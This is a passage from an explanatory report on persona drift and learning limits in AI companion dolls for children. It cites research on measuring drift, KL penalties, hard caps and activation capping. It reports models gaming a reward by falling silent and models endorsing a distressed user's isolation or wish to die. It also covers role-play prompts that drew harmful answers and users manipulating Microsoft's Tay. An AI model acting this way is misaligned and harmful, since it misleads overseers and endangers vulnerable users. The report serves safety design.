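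A more serious weakness of probe questions is that they can miss drift in unprompted behaviour. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments, led by one of its co-authors, in which models still answered direct questions in character while their unprompted behaviour drifted. A doll could keep saying that it comforts cross children long after it had stopped doing so. In the 2026 study, four judge models therefore scored what the character said in each stretch of four messages against how it had behaved in the opening stretch. A doll maker needs to score the doll's behaviour in ordinary play in a similar way.

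### Scoring replies with a judge

A judge is a person or another model that marks replies against a written guide. Unlike a distance, the mark can reflect whether a change is for the worse. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, built a test of this sort for AI programming assistants, and it runs in five steps:

1. Copy everything the model has received up to a chosen point in a real session.
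2. Add a probe question to the copy, such as "Are we friends?", and collect the reply. The real session carries on undisturbed.
3. Ask the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length, broken into the same turns.
4. Have a judge score both replies from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the intended assistant), without telling it which is which.
5. Subtract the score after the real session from the score after the filler.

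The filler matters because a very long text can make a model's replies worse whatever the text contains. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after a real session, so its drift was 0.83 points. A model can also drift little because it was far from the intended behaviour to begin with. Claude Opus 4.1 showed practically no drift, but it scored only 0.88 after filler and 0.93 after the session. A maker should therefore look at both scores as well as the gap.

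A toymaker would have to rewrite the scoring guide. Ding and colleagues wanted an assistant that says it has no personal preferences, so a model loses points for naming a favourite programming language. But a doll that says it loves dragons may be following its profile exactly. For the doll, a score of 3 could mean that the reply matches the sample replies for that situation, and a score of 0 could mean that it breaks a fixed rule.

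Measured drift also depends on the judge. When Ding and colleagues had five judges from different model families score replies from a larger set of sessions, the average drift ranged from −0.12 to +0.17, so even its direction depended on the judge. The judges were more consistent about which models drifted most. A maker can therefore trust comparisons between models scored by the same judge more than the scores themselves, and should have people score a sample of the replies.

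### Measuring inside the model

The last measure uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, rather than the wording of its replies. Some directions among these numbers correspond to recognisable qualities of the model's behaviour. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction that tracks how closely a model is keeping to its usual role as a helpful assistant.

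They started with 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. They wrote five system prompts for each role and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. For each role, they averaged the activations over the replies that played it convincingly, and they did the same for the model answering as itself. The direction is the model's own average minus the average of all the roles. They place a new reply by calculating how far its activations lie along this direction.

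When the researchers put a model into a role and then made a harmful request, models positioned further from the assistant end complied more often, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from that end, and the demon gave more harmful replies. Distance is a poor guide to danger in this case for the same reason as in the example of the two dolls.

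A doll's drift is also harder to measure because its maker wants it to play a character, and it may start some way from the assistant end. The maker could build a different direction, from the average activations for replies that fit the doll's profile to the average for replies that are too rough. This still assumes that roughness corresponds to a straight line through the activations. Lu and colleagues suspect that the same assumption is only partly true even for the assistant role.

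### What a maker can measure on a rented model

A toymaker that rents its model gets only text back from the supplier, which rules out some of these methods.

| Measure | What it requires | Can a maker use it with a rented model? |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between types of reply | Many replies to the same message, and a way to sort them | Yes |
| KL divergence between tokens | Probabilities for every possible next token, before and after | Usually not in full |
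| Distance between embeddings | Fixed probe questions and an embedding model | Yes |
| A judge's score | A scoring guide, a judge and a control conversation | Yes |
| Position along an activation direction | The activations behind each reply | No, unless the model's owner measures it |

Luo, Laban, Ding and their colleagues all worked with rented models. A toymaker that rents its model can easily copy a session, because its software already assembles the model's whole input at every turn. The software can resend that input with a probe question added, and the child never hears the answer. A toymaker that runs an openly available model, as Gupta and Hsu did, can use all the measures in the table.

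Testing a real child's doll means running extra tests on the child's private conversation. The maker could run them during the session and keep only the scores, or use simulated children and accept less realistic results.

### Evidence that models drift

Early evidence of drift came from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They made two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts, such as one to reply in French and another to be joyful. They then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and used a short program to check whether the reply obeyed the prompt. Across 200 conversations, the copy under test obeyed its own prompt less as the rounds went on and gradually began to obey its partner's. GPT-3.5 also drifted.

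Li and colleagues suspected that drift comes from attention, the mechanism that determines how heavily a model draws on each earlier piece of text. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt held steady within a reply and dropped from one turn to the next. They offer this only as a hypothesis, since attention to the prompt and adherence to it could decline together without one causing the other. The models are obsolete, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about a doll sold in 2026.

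Later work also found that models pick up their partner's manner. In Luo and Laban's conversations, human checkers looked for "echoing", where one model slips into the other's role. They found it in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models, when the software kept the history in the standard way. It disappeared when the software labelled every past message, from each model's point of view, as its own or its partner's. So what looks like a fault in the model may be a fault in the toymaker's code. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates and found that some models pulled their partners towards their own style, while others, such as GPT-4.1 nano, readily took on their partner's. A doll built on a model that adapts this readily might pick up more of a shouting child's manner, though the debates did not involve children.

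Drift does not always make a model less safe. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models and kept them talking for over 100 rounds. The models gradually went back to sounding like ordinary assistants, especially when the user gave them practical tasks. They also refused more of the unsafe requests than at the start. Even the longest conversations fitted within the amount of text each model could process at once, so exceeding that limit did not cause the drift.

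This kind of fading is less reassuring in a doll. Arif and colleagues' tests showed that an ordinary assistant writes for adults unless told otherwise, so a doll that loses its character may also stop using sentences simple enough for a child.

Lu and colleagues found that models can also drift from the ordinary assistant role. They tested three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with no system prompt. Other AI models played the users, in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing help, but moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The results were similar whichever of three other models played the user.

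The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Much of this drift is therefore a reaction to what the user has just said, and a change of subject can reverse it. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B took on a criminal's role, then returned to its usual range after answering a series of ordinary how-to questions.

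### How common drift is, and when it begins

The widest comparison is by Ding and colleagues, who had 23 models from ten organisations continue from points in one long programming session. On five questions about the model's own tastes and experience as a programmer, 17 of the 23 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after filler. Most of the 23 were continuing a session in which a different model had written the assistant's side. Neither the company behind a model nor its use of step-by-step reasoning predicted how much it drifted. Results from September 2026 are just as mixed, with a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. A toymaker therefore has to test the model it rents, and test again when the supplier replaces it.

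Across 57 sessions, Ding and colleagues found drift already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints, after which it declined slightly. Dongre and colleagues found that divergence in conversations of around ten turns settled around a level that differed between models, and that reminders of the goal lowered it. These experiments mostly did not show the gradual increase that people tend to expect. A maker who tests only at the end of a long session may therefore measure the size of the drift but miss that it began in the first few minutes.

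### From adults and programmers to children

None of these experiments involved a child playing with a doll. Luo and Laban's simulated clients were aged 18 to 65, Lu and colleagues simulated their users, and Ding and colleagues used programmers' sessions. The basic mechanism should carry over, because a doll's model also composes each reply from everything in its context. Ding and colleagues also found that shuffled or unrelated sessions shifted a model about as much as the original one, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the details of one programmer's work. The size of the effect in a doll is much less certain.

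Children's turns are short. Ding and colleagues' models were given about 30,000 characters of conversation before each probe. If a child and a doll exchange about 40 words per turn, they would need more than a hundred turns to produce that much text, and a small offline doll that takes in only 1,000 tokens could never process all of it at once. But Li and colleagues saw drift within eight rounds, and some of Ding and colleagues' models drifted almost at once, so short sessions don't guarantee that a doll won't drift.

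The closest evidence on children comes from Arif and colleagues, who also ran conversations of five questions and answers with a model playing a child aged 7 to 11. Some models that had done well on single questions got worse over the follow-up questions. Llama-3.2-3B, the model behind the toys in Xiao and colleagues' workshop, had one of the steepest declines. The simulated children were imperfect, since reviewers rated 70% of their questions as clearly childlike, 26% as having minor problems and 4% as not childlike at all. Five exchanges are also very few for a child's pretend game.

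Results for teenagers likewise suggest that testing with single requests is not enough. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), GLM-4-32B ranked sixth on single requests and first in longer conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

Makers can test conversations of several lengths. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for AI companion characters, generates its 1,300 conversations separately at one, three, five and seven turns, and a judge marks each whole conversation as safe or unsafe. But a longer conversation has more chances to include an unsafe reply, even if the doll's behaviour doesn't drift. A doll with a constant 2% chance of an unsafe reply at each turn would fail 2% of one-turn conversations and 13% of seven-turn ones. To find drift, a tester has to compare the seventh reply with the first.

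### Why emotional talk matters most

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the messages that pushed models away from the assistant role included emotional confessions and requests to write in a particular voice. A child's play contains a good deal of this kind of message, such as "be a scary dragon". Practical questions and well-defined tasks kept the models in the assistant role, but a six-year-old brings few of those to a plush toy. The doll's system prompt might help keep it in that role, or might push it further away by giving it a character to play. Lu and colleagues' models had no system prompt, so their results don't show which would happen.

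Ding and colleagues found the same weakness with their probes. In six of the models that drifted, the average gap was 0.63 points on questions about the relationship, such as "Are we friends?" and "What do you think of me?", compared with 0.09 on questions such as "What is your name?" There was almost no gap on factual questions, such as the capital of France. A doll could therefore pass a test of general knowledge and its own name even if its answers about friendship had changed a great deal.

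A bad reply matters most when a child is lonely or upset. In one of Lu and colleagues' test conversations, a simulated adult user told Qwen 3 32B about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. The model promised to be with the user forever, did not encourage other company, and missed a possible hint of suicide. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens, and the user was not a child. But a toy sold as a best friend invites the same kind of talk. If a maker can run only a few probes, most should concern anger, sadness, secrets and friendship, and the maker should run them both early and late in a session.

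## Limits on how far learning may move the doll

A drift limit caps how far the doll's behaviour may move from its generic profile. Suppose the plush companion has no such limit on its roughness setting, and the maker uses a stronger learning rule than the one that added 0.02 after each session. The child plays roughly, so the rule treats 0.9 as the roughness this child wants, and each session closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Roughness starts at 0.1, so the first session adds a tenth of 0.8 and raises it to 0.18. It reaches 0.25 after two sessions and 0.62 after ten. After n sessions it is 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ.

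If learning moves the doll's behaviour too far, the child may do little to correct it. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021), a survey of robots that learn from people's reactions, reports that people tend to give more reward than punishment, and less feedback of any kind as the learning goes on. Six-year-olds may complain more readily, but a maker shouldn't rely on them to do so.

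### Hard caps

With a hard cap, the software calculates the new value after each session and stores 0.2 if the result is higher. Roughness goes from 0.1 to 0.18 to 0.2 and then goes no higher, however roughly the child plays.

Storing the capped value lets the doll become gentler sooner when the child's interests change. Suppose the software instead lets a hidden roughness value climb to 0.62 and only reduces it to 0.2 when writing the system prompt. If the child then loses interest in dragons and the pull reverses towards 0.1, the hidden value takes 16 sessions to fall below 0.2, and the doll stays at its roughest until then. If the software stores the capped value, roughness falls to 0.19 after one session.

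*PERSONA* (2026) describes a hard cap that works inside a model. At every turn, its software predicts how far to adjust each of five personality traits, clips each adjustment to between −2 and 2, and by default ignores any smaller than 0.5 in magnitude. It then adds the result to the model's activations for that reply. The cap limits the size of the adjustment, but it doesn't guarantee that the reply will be only that much more outgoing. Similarly, a doll with a stored roughness of 0.2 may still act roughly.

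A maker also has to decide which parts of the doll's behaviour to cap. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), a design for AI agents that change with use, keeps a core identity under control and lets the surface persona, including its tone, drift freely. This split is reasonable for an agent whose actions matter more than its manner. A child's doll needs a cap on tone too, because tone includes roughness.

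### Penalties on a single trait

A penalty makes movement away from the profile costly without forbidding it. For roughness, the software could choose the value x that makes this sum as small as possible:

(x − 0.9)² + λ(x − 0.1)²

The first term grows as x moves away from what the child's play asks for, and the second grows as x moves away from the profile. The number λ sets how much the second term counts. The sum is smallest at

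x = (0.9 + 0.1λ) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the doll's roughness settles halfway, at 0.5. With λ = 3 it settles at 0.3, and with λ = 7 at 0.2, the upper limit. So the penalty keeps roughness within the permitted range only if λ is at least 7.

That figure depends on the strength of the pull, which the maker doesn't control. If a visiting cousin also loves the growling, the pull might double, which would double the first term.

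| Strength of the pull towards 0.9 | Roughness with λ = 7 | Roughness with a hard cap |
|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| As in the example | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Twice as strong | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Four times as strong | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The penalty is least effective when a child's play pushes the doll hardest. It can also be too strict. If another child's play would move the doll only 0.2, which the profile allows, the same penalty limits the move to about 0.11. One advantage of a penalty is that a passing whim moves the doll less than a lasting preference does. A maker can keep this advantage and still enforce a firm limit by using a mild penalty inside a hard cap.

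### Penalties on a language model

The same choice arises when the learning rule changes the model's weights. There is no single setting to cap, so developers usually penalise the KL divergence from the reference policy. Training then aims to maximise

average reward − β × KL

The reward is a score for each reply, such as how pleased the child seemed, and β does the job of λ. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing. That requires reward − β × ln(new probability / reference probability) to be the same for every reply. Rearranging gives

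new probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In the earlier example, a fresh doll answered "Roar at me!" with a soft growl 70% of the time, a joke 25% and a pretend threat 5%. Suppose the child laughs only at the threats, so a threat earns a reward of 1 and the other replies earn 0.

| β | Factor by which the formula multiplies threats, before rescaling | Share of threats after learning | KL divergence, in nats |
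|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 28% | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 74% | 1.66 |

Only the ratio of reward to β matters. If β is 1 and the child's laughter earns a reward of 2 instead of 1, threats rise to 28%, just as they would if the maker halved β instead.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, ran into this problem when training a language model. Once the model found a strategy with a high enough reward, the fixed penalty made no difference. A penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the model from learning anything. They abandoned the fixed penalty and built a model that could not exceed a set KL budget.

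Errors in the reward can make the problem worse. Suppose the reward is the number of minutes the child keeps talking, and one afternoon the doll makes an odd remark and then mistakes six hours of television for the child's talk. With β = 1, an extra 14 minutes of reward is enough to raise a reply's probability from one in a million to about half. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that when a reward has rare but enormous errors of this kind, a model can get a very high measured reward at a very small KL divergence while being no more useful than before. A bounded reward prevents this, so a maker that scores minutes of talk should stop counting at, say, ten.

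### Stating the limit directly

In constrained optimisation, the software maximises the average reward while keeping the KL divergence at or below a stated limit. With a limit of 0.1 nats, the dragon example ends with threats at about 17%, and a louder laugh doesn't change that. The software in effect adjusts β to meet the limit, using about 0.72 when a threat earns a reward of 1 and about 1.45 when it earns 2.

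The maker can also constrain the outcome it cares about. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) frame the task as maximising average reward while keeping average loss at or below a tolerance, α. If the loss is 1 for a reply that is too rough and 0 for any other, α = 0.1 allows an average of at most one rough reply in ten. They point out that people usually know what risk they will accept, but most training methods require a divergence limit or a penalty weight, which people can only find by trial and error. Constraining the loss directly is difficult because the software has to estimate it for a changed doll before any child has used that doll.

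### Why a drift limit does not limit harm

Suppose the fresh doll gives an unacceptable reply, such as instructions for using matches, one time in a million. The maker sets a drift limit of 0.1 nats, which sounds strict. To find how common the reply could become, sort all replies into two types, unacceptable and everything else. If p is the unacceptable share in the fresh doll and q is the share now, the formula becomes

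KL = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

If p = 0.000001, then q = 0.012 gives a first term of 0.012 × ln(12,000), or 0.113, and a second term of about −0.012. The total is 0.101, just over the limit of 0.1 nats, while q = 0.0119 comes in just under it. A doll that stays within the limit can therefore give the unacceptable reply about 1.2% of the time, or some 12,000 times as often as before. In 50 replies at that rate, the chance of at least one unacceptable reply is about 45%.

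This worst case happens only if learning uses all the change it is allowed on that one reply, which requires the reward to favour it. But a child who finds forbidden answers thrilling could provide that reward.

Tightening the limit enough to keep the unacceptable reply below one in 100,000 would leave the doll hardly able to learn anything. The limit would have to be about 0.000014 nats, which would let the share of jokes rise from 25% to only 25.2%. At 0.1 nats, jokes could rise to 46%, a change a child might notice and enjoy. KL divergence increases very little when a rare reply becomes less rare, so no single limit both permits useful learning and keeps dangerous replies rare.

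Cohen and colleagues trained a model to play a teacher, with a reward based on how positive a simulated student's answers sounded and a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. An empty answer from the student counted as neutral, which was a safe score. The 20-nat teacher used much of its budget on saying nothing in the first few replies, and staying silent after that used almost no more. The 10-nat teacher did the same, but less completely. A judge model rated the original model's conversations above the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7% of comparisons. Lengthening the conversation on the same budget did not make silence less frequent. A maker should therefore limit the total for a conversation, since a low average per word can hide one permanent change near the start.

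They also prove that closeness doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next. Even if a fresh doll is close to the behaviour the maker intended, and the child's doll is close to the fresh doll, the child's doll can still do things that the intended behaviour rules out completely.

The doll needs fixed rules as well as a drift limit. In the KL solution, a reply with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, because the solution multiplies that probability by a factor based on the reward. A written instruction doesn't make the probability zero, since the model can break it, so the maker has to block the reply outside the model. Even a block that misses one attempt in a hundred would cut the 1.2% to 0.012%.

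Prinster and colleagues use a different measure of distance, and limit the ratio of each reply's new probability to its reference probability. For the doll whose answers to "Roar at me!" have moved to 40% growls, 20% jokes and 40% threats, a ratio limit of 3 first cuts threats to 15%, three times their original 5%. The shares then add up to 75%, and rescaling them to 100% gives 53% growls, 27% jokes and 20% threats. Threats end up at four times their original share, so the limit is slightly looser than it looks. But it applies to every reply separately, so the one-in-a-million reply that had grown to 1.2% falls back to about three in a million.

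To apply the limit, the software generates a reply from the changed model and sometimes rejects it and tries again. In this example it would reject one reply in four, so the child would wait longer. The software also needs the probability of each reply under both models, which a toymaker with a rented model usually can't get.

### Repeating the profile during the conversation

Limits on learning do not prevent drift within a conversation, which happens without any change to the model or the stored settings. The simplest remedy is for the software to insert the profile, or part of it, into the model's input again as the conversation goes on. The child never hears the inserted text.

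Leins and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with symptoms of ADHD talking to a friend about school. Without intervention, the symptoms faded from the student's talk. The researchers scored the symptoms from 0 to 54 and inserted one of three texts: a two-sentence reminder to stay in character, the whole character description, or a fresh instruction, written by a separate model, about whichever behaviour had drifted. Some insertions followed a fixed schedule, and others came only when the score had moved too far.

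| Text inserted | When | Average score, first to last check | Reduction in the later rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 27.5 to 7.6 | |
| Short reminder | Fixed schedule | 26.9 to 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After drift | 26.6 to 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole description | Fixed schedule | 26.3 to 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole description | After drift | 26.2 to 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | After drift | 26.6 to 18.9 | 87% |

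None of the methods stopped the drift completely. Even with specific instructions, the score fell by nearly eight points, partly because much of the fall came before the first insertion could take effect. Waiting to detect drift before each insertion worked no better overall than inserting on a fixed schedule, and it usually led to more insertions. A toymaker can therefore start with a fixed schedule and skip the monitoring.

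The 87% is less certain than it looks, because the instructions targeted the same 18 items that the judges scored. The model may have learned to satisfy the questionnaire more than to play the student well. The researchers also didn't test specific instructions on a fixed schedule or measure whether any of the insertions made the conversation less natural. Still, specific instructions suit a doll, because "You have growled in each of your last four replies, so be a sleepy dragon now" is more useful than "remember your character".

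Ding and colleagues got a much larger effect from a single insertion. Their "anchor" is a scripted exchange of four messages, about 78 tokens long. It states that the model is an AI assistant with no tastes or feelings about the user, then gives an example of a correctly formatted answer. In ten of their long sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the anchor raised the average score for assistant-like behaviour from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. Exchanges of the same shape about unrelated matters, such as converting kilometres to metres, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the benefit comes from any orderly interruption. Stating the instruction both before the session and just before the question raised the score slightly more than the anchor did, to 2.99.

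These scores come close to testing whether a model follows an instruction it has just received, because the anchor contains a denial of having preferences and the scoring guide gives high scores for that same denial. A doll that loves dragons would need a different anchor, and nobody has tested one on a child's game. However, scores were still near the maximum about 100 messages later, whereas in the experiment by Leins and colleagues they tended to fall again between insertions. This is probably because Ding and colleagues left the anchor in the conversation, while Leins and colleagues removed each insertion after one reply.

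The anchor's position and content matter too. On four Claude models, it worked better as a recent message than as part of the system prompt, by 0.15 to 0.43 points. Models followed a separate rule about one-line answers at least 93% of the time when the anchor included the example, but only about 30% of the time when it contained the identity reminder alone. A doll's anchor should therefore contain a sample reply of the right length as well as a description of its character. On other strict formatting tasks, the full anchor raised the pass rate from 82% to 90%, but the unrelated exchange did almost as well. In a small offline doll that can take in 1,000 tokens, the anchor's 78 tokens would take up a noticeable but acceptable share.

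### Starting the conversation again

When a session ends, the conversation stops affecting the doll unless it changed the doll's memory or trait settings. The next session starts with the same system prompt as on the first day, plus whatever the memory and trait settings supply.

Shortening the conversation isn't enough. Programming assistants often replace a long history with a summary to save space. Ding and colleagues measured drift before and after 169 such replacements and found an average change of −0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 3, which is too small to matter. If a summary mentions an hour of fierce dragon play, the doll may well stay fierce.

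Changing the subject is a milder reset, and it is also incomplete. How-to questions drew Qwen 3 32B out of its criminal role, but when Lu and colleagues then asked it for help with a fake passport, it refused in only half of the reruns.

A full reset makes the doll forget the game, and a doll that forgets Biscuit the dragon every 20 minutes will annoy its owner. The software can save a few plain facts, such as the dragon's name and where the treasure is, and drop the wording of the conversation. But the saved notes can bring drift back. A note that the child "loves the scary voice" would restart the growling in a new session. Resets can also come too late for a model that drifts almost at once.

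### Capping the model's activations

Activation capping works inside the model while it writes. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position along the assistant direction they had found, and corrected the activations whenever they fell below it:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it, and τ is the minimum allowed position. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2 units of v and brings the position up to 5. If the position is 7, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so the formula changes nothing.

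The researchers chose the minimum using 912,000 sample replies, some in the model's usual role and some in other characters. The 25th percentile, the value that a quarter of the samples fell below, gave the best trade-off and is close to the usual assistant's average. One layer wasn't enough, so they applied the minimum in 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80.

The test used 1,100 prompts designed to obtain harmful answers by asking the model to play a character who would comply. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. It did not lower the models' overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, and some scores improved slightly. Before capping, the prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models tested, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed with capping in place.

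Lu and colleagues also replayed troubling conversations with the cap on and the user's messages unchanged. Capped Qwen's replies still comforted the user who was withdrawing from other people, but now suggested that the user connect with them. In another conversation, uncapped Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version's reply identified the messages as a sign of serious distress. These are single examples, but they involve the kind of lonely, emotional conversation in which drift is most dangerous in a doll.

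Capping would probably interfere somewhat with a doll's character, because it keeps the model close to an ordinary assistant. Encouragingly, Qwen still played its assigned role under the cap, but nobody measured whether it was fun. A maker could instead find a direction for roughness and set a maximum on it, which only requires replacing min with max in the formula. No one has shown that this works for roughness. Ding and colleagues found that steering a model along one direction did not restore their behaviour scores, so a direction that tracks a change doesn't always control it.

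*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B in which capping only while the model wrote its replies kept those replies near the assistant end. While the model was reading the user's messages, its position along the direction was much the same with or without the cap, and seemed to reflect the user more than the model. A maker that monitors a doll this way should therefore take readings from the doll's replies, because readings taken while the doll processes the child's words may reflect how rough the child is.

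A toymaker that rents its model has to rely on repeated profiles, resets and filters, unless its supplier offers capping as a service.

### Choosing the limit

The maker should base the plush companion's cap of 0.2 on people's judgments of the doll's replies. It can generate replies at 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, both in a new session and half an hour into a dragon game, and ask parents and child specialists which are acceptable for a six-year-old. If they first object at 0.25, the maker should set the cap at 0.2.

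Traits can also combine badly, even when each is within its limits. A doll at the top of its range for silliness, talkativeness and roughness may be unbearable. Four traits with two extremes each give 16 combinations, few enough to test them all.

A limit on measured behaviour must allow for chance. An unchanged doll exceeds 0.015 nats in about 5% of 200-reply tests, so an alarm set at that level would give about 18 false alarms a year if the maker checked daily. Counting the bad replies directly works better. Suppose a new doll gives rough replies to an angry child 5% of the time, and the maker acts when it finds 20 or more in 200. An unchanged doll would reach 20 in only about 0.3% of tests, while a doll whose rate had risen to 20% would almost always be caught. A doll at 10% would trigger the alarm only about half the time, so the maker may want larger samples.

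Prinster and colleagues offer a way to calculate the limit from the rate of bad replies the maker will tolerate. The maker collects replies from a version it already trusts and marks the bad ones. It then estimates how common bad replies would be under different ratio limits, giving more weight to replies that the changed doll would give more often. It starts with the strictest limit and loosens it, stopping before the estimate plus a safety margin exceeds the tolerated rate. If even the strictest limit fails, the doll keeps the trusted behaviour.

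A limit found this way doesn't always make a system less useful. In a test on designing sequences, the share of unusable designs quickly rose above 80% without a limit. Moderate limits slightly improved the best results because the system wasted fewer attempts. However, the limits that helped still allowed more than 60% of designs to be unusable, and no toymaker could accept that rate of bad replies.

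The guarantee is also an average over many conversations, so it doesn't protect each child equally, and it can fail if children start asking different things from those in the sample. It can't certify limits on very rare events either, because with 1,000 trusted replies the safety margin alone is at least about 0.1%. The method therefore suits a limit on growling better than a rule about matches.

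Whatever the total limit is, the software has to measure change from the generic profile. If it compares the doll only with last week's version and allows a change of 0.02 a week, roughness can go from 0.1 to 0.9 in 40 weeks without breaking the limit. A weekly limit is still useful alongside the total one because it gives parents time to notice a change.

### What the doll should do at the limit

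When a stored trait reaches its cap, the doll can keep playing. If the child asks for a scarier dragon, the doll can say that this is its biggest roar and ask what the dragon does next. The learning rule should still be able to lower the trait.

If measured drift exceeds the limit, it needs a stronger response, starting with the simplest remedy. The software can insert a specific correction with a sample reply, then test a copy of the conversation again. If the replies in the copy are still too rough, the doll can bring the game to a natural end and start a new session with only the plain facts. If the new session is also too rough, the cause is in the notes, the trait settings or the model, and the maker should roll them back to an earlier saved state. If a factory-fresh doll fails the same test, rolling back won't help, because the fault is in the design.

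The software should not restart a conversation in which a child is upset or is describing something that has happened to them. A doll that forgets what the child has just confided and offers a riddle could teach the child not to tell anyone else. The software should instead continue the conversation and replace any reply that breaks a fixed rule with one that people have written and checked in advance. Cohen and colleagues propose a similar solution in theory, a reference model that declines to choose and asks for help when it is unsure what a trusted person would do. They had no practical way to build one, but a toymaker can approximate it by having the doll name a safe adult whenever it has no acceptable reply of its own.

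## Limits on what the doll may learn, and whether it should learn at all

Besides capping how far learning may move the doll's behaviour, a maker can restrict which behaviours learning may change, however large the change. Suppose that when a child says "Roar at me!", the doll may learn to prefer soft growls or jokes, and nothing else. Before any learning, it jokes 25% of the time. If the child loves jokes and the doll learns to joke every time, the KL divergence is ln(1/0.25), or 1.39 nats. That is about 14 times the 0.1-nat limit in the earlier example, but parents are unlikely to mind the change. A doll that stays within 0.1 nats, however, could give a dangerous reply 12,000 times as often as before.

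### Learning among approved options

*Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind for robots, including one that feeds people. Before each bite, the robot's software lists the decisions to be made, such as where to put the plate, which sauce to use and what signal should start the next bite. Fixed constraints written by engineers rule out some combinations of choices, such as any that would make the arm hit something, but many usually remain. Learning adds personal constraints, based on, for example, how much the user minds the arm blocking their view, and the software looks for a combination that satisfies both sets. Personal constraints can only remove options, so they can never bring back one that the engineers ruled out.

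The fixed constraints also apply while the robot experiments. It picks the safe option whose reception it is least sure of, asks the user or watches the reaction, and updates its learned constraints. A robot that only repeats past successes learns little. In a simulation where the robot fetched books, a version that only repeated successes settled on the first book the user liked. A doll could likewise keep offering dragons because the child once liked them, so it should sometimes offer something else, such as an octopus.

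In a web study, 60 people compared the method's choices with unpersonalised ones over five imagined meals, and they significantly preferred the personalised choices at every meal after the first. The other evidence is three simulations and one demonstration with a real robot, and none of it involved children. Silver and colleagues point out that the method is only as safe as the constraints people write for it.

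One detail is especially useful for a doll. The robot keeps the user's taste in sauces as free text, which a language model writes and interprets. But the text can only select ketchup, barbecue sauce or no sauce, so the worst a wrong note can do is put the wrong sauce on the chips. For the plush companion, the maker could set up similar lists:

| What the child's use may change | Approved options | Cost of a wrong guess |
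|---|---|---|
| The animal in stories and games | 40 animals | A story about the wrong animal |
| Difficulty of riddles | Five levels | A bored or puzzled child |
| Length of replies | Three settings | A doll that talks too much or too little |

Insults, secrets and threats are on none of these lists, so the doll cannot learn them, however much a child laughs. Because children sometimes provoke a toy for fun, the maker could also let only a parent, not the learning rule, change the doll's roughness, within the cap.

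These lists limit what the doll chooses, but a language model writes the words. A story about an approved animal can contain an unsuitable sentence, so the doll still needs its fixed rules and filter.

### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows what can happen without such limits. The company released it on Twitter in March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24, and advertised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Users soon got it to post racist and other abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. In its apology, Microsoft said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had missed the weakness that a coordinated group exploited.

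Some of the worst posts by Microsoft's chatbot Tay came from users telling it to repeat what they wrote, which requires no learning. In its apology, Microsoft did not say how many of the other offensive posts resulted from learning. If Tay had been able to learn only which approved topics people liked, nobody could have taught it a slur, but it would still have needed a filter to stop it from repeating one.

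A doll in one home has far fewer people trying to corrupt it than Tay did, though an older brother may try. The risk is closer to Tay's if the maker pools what every doll learns into one shared model, because a few families could then change how all the other families' dolls behave.

### Harmless notes that weaken safety

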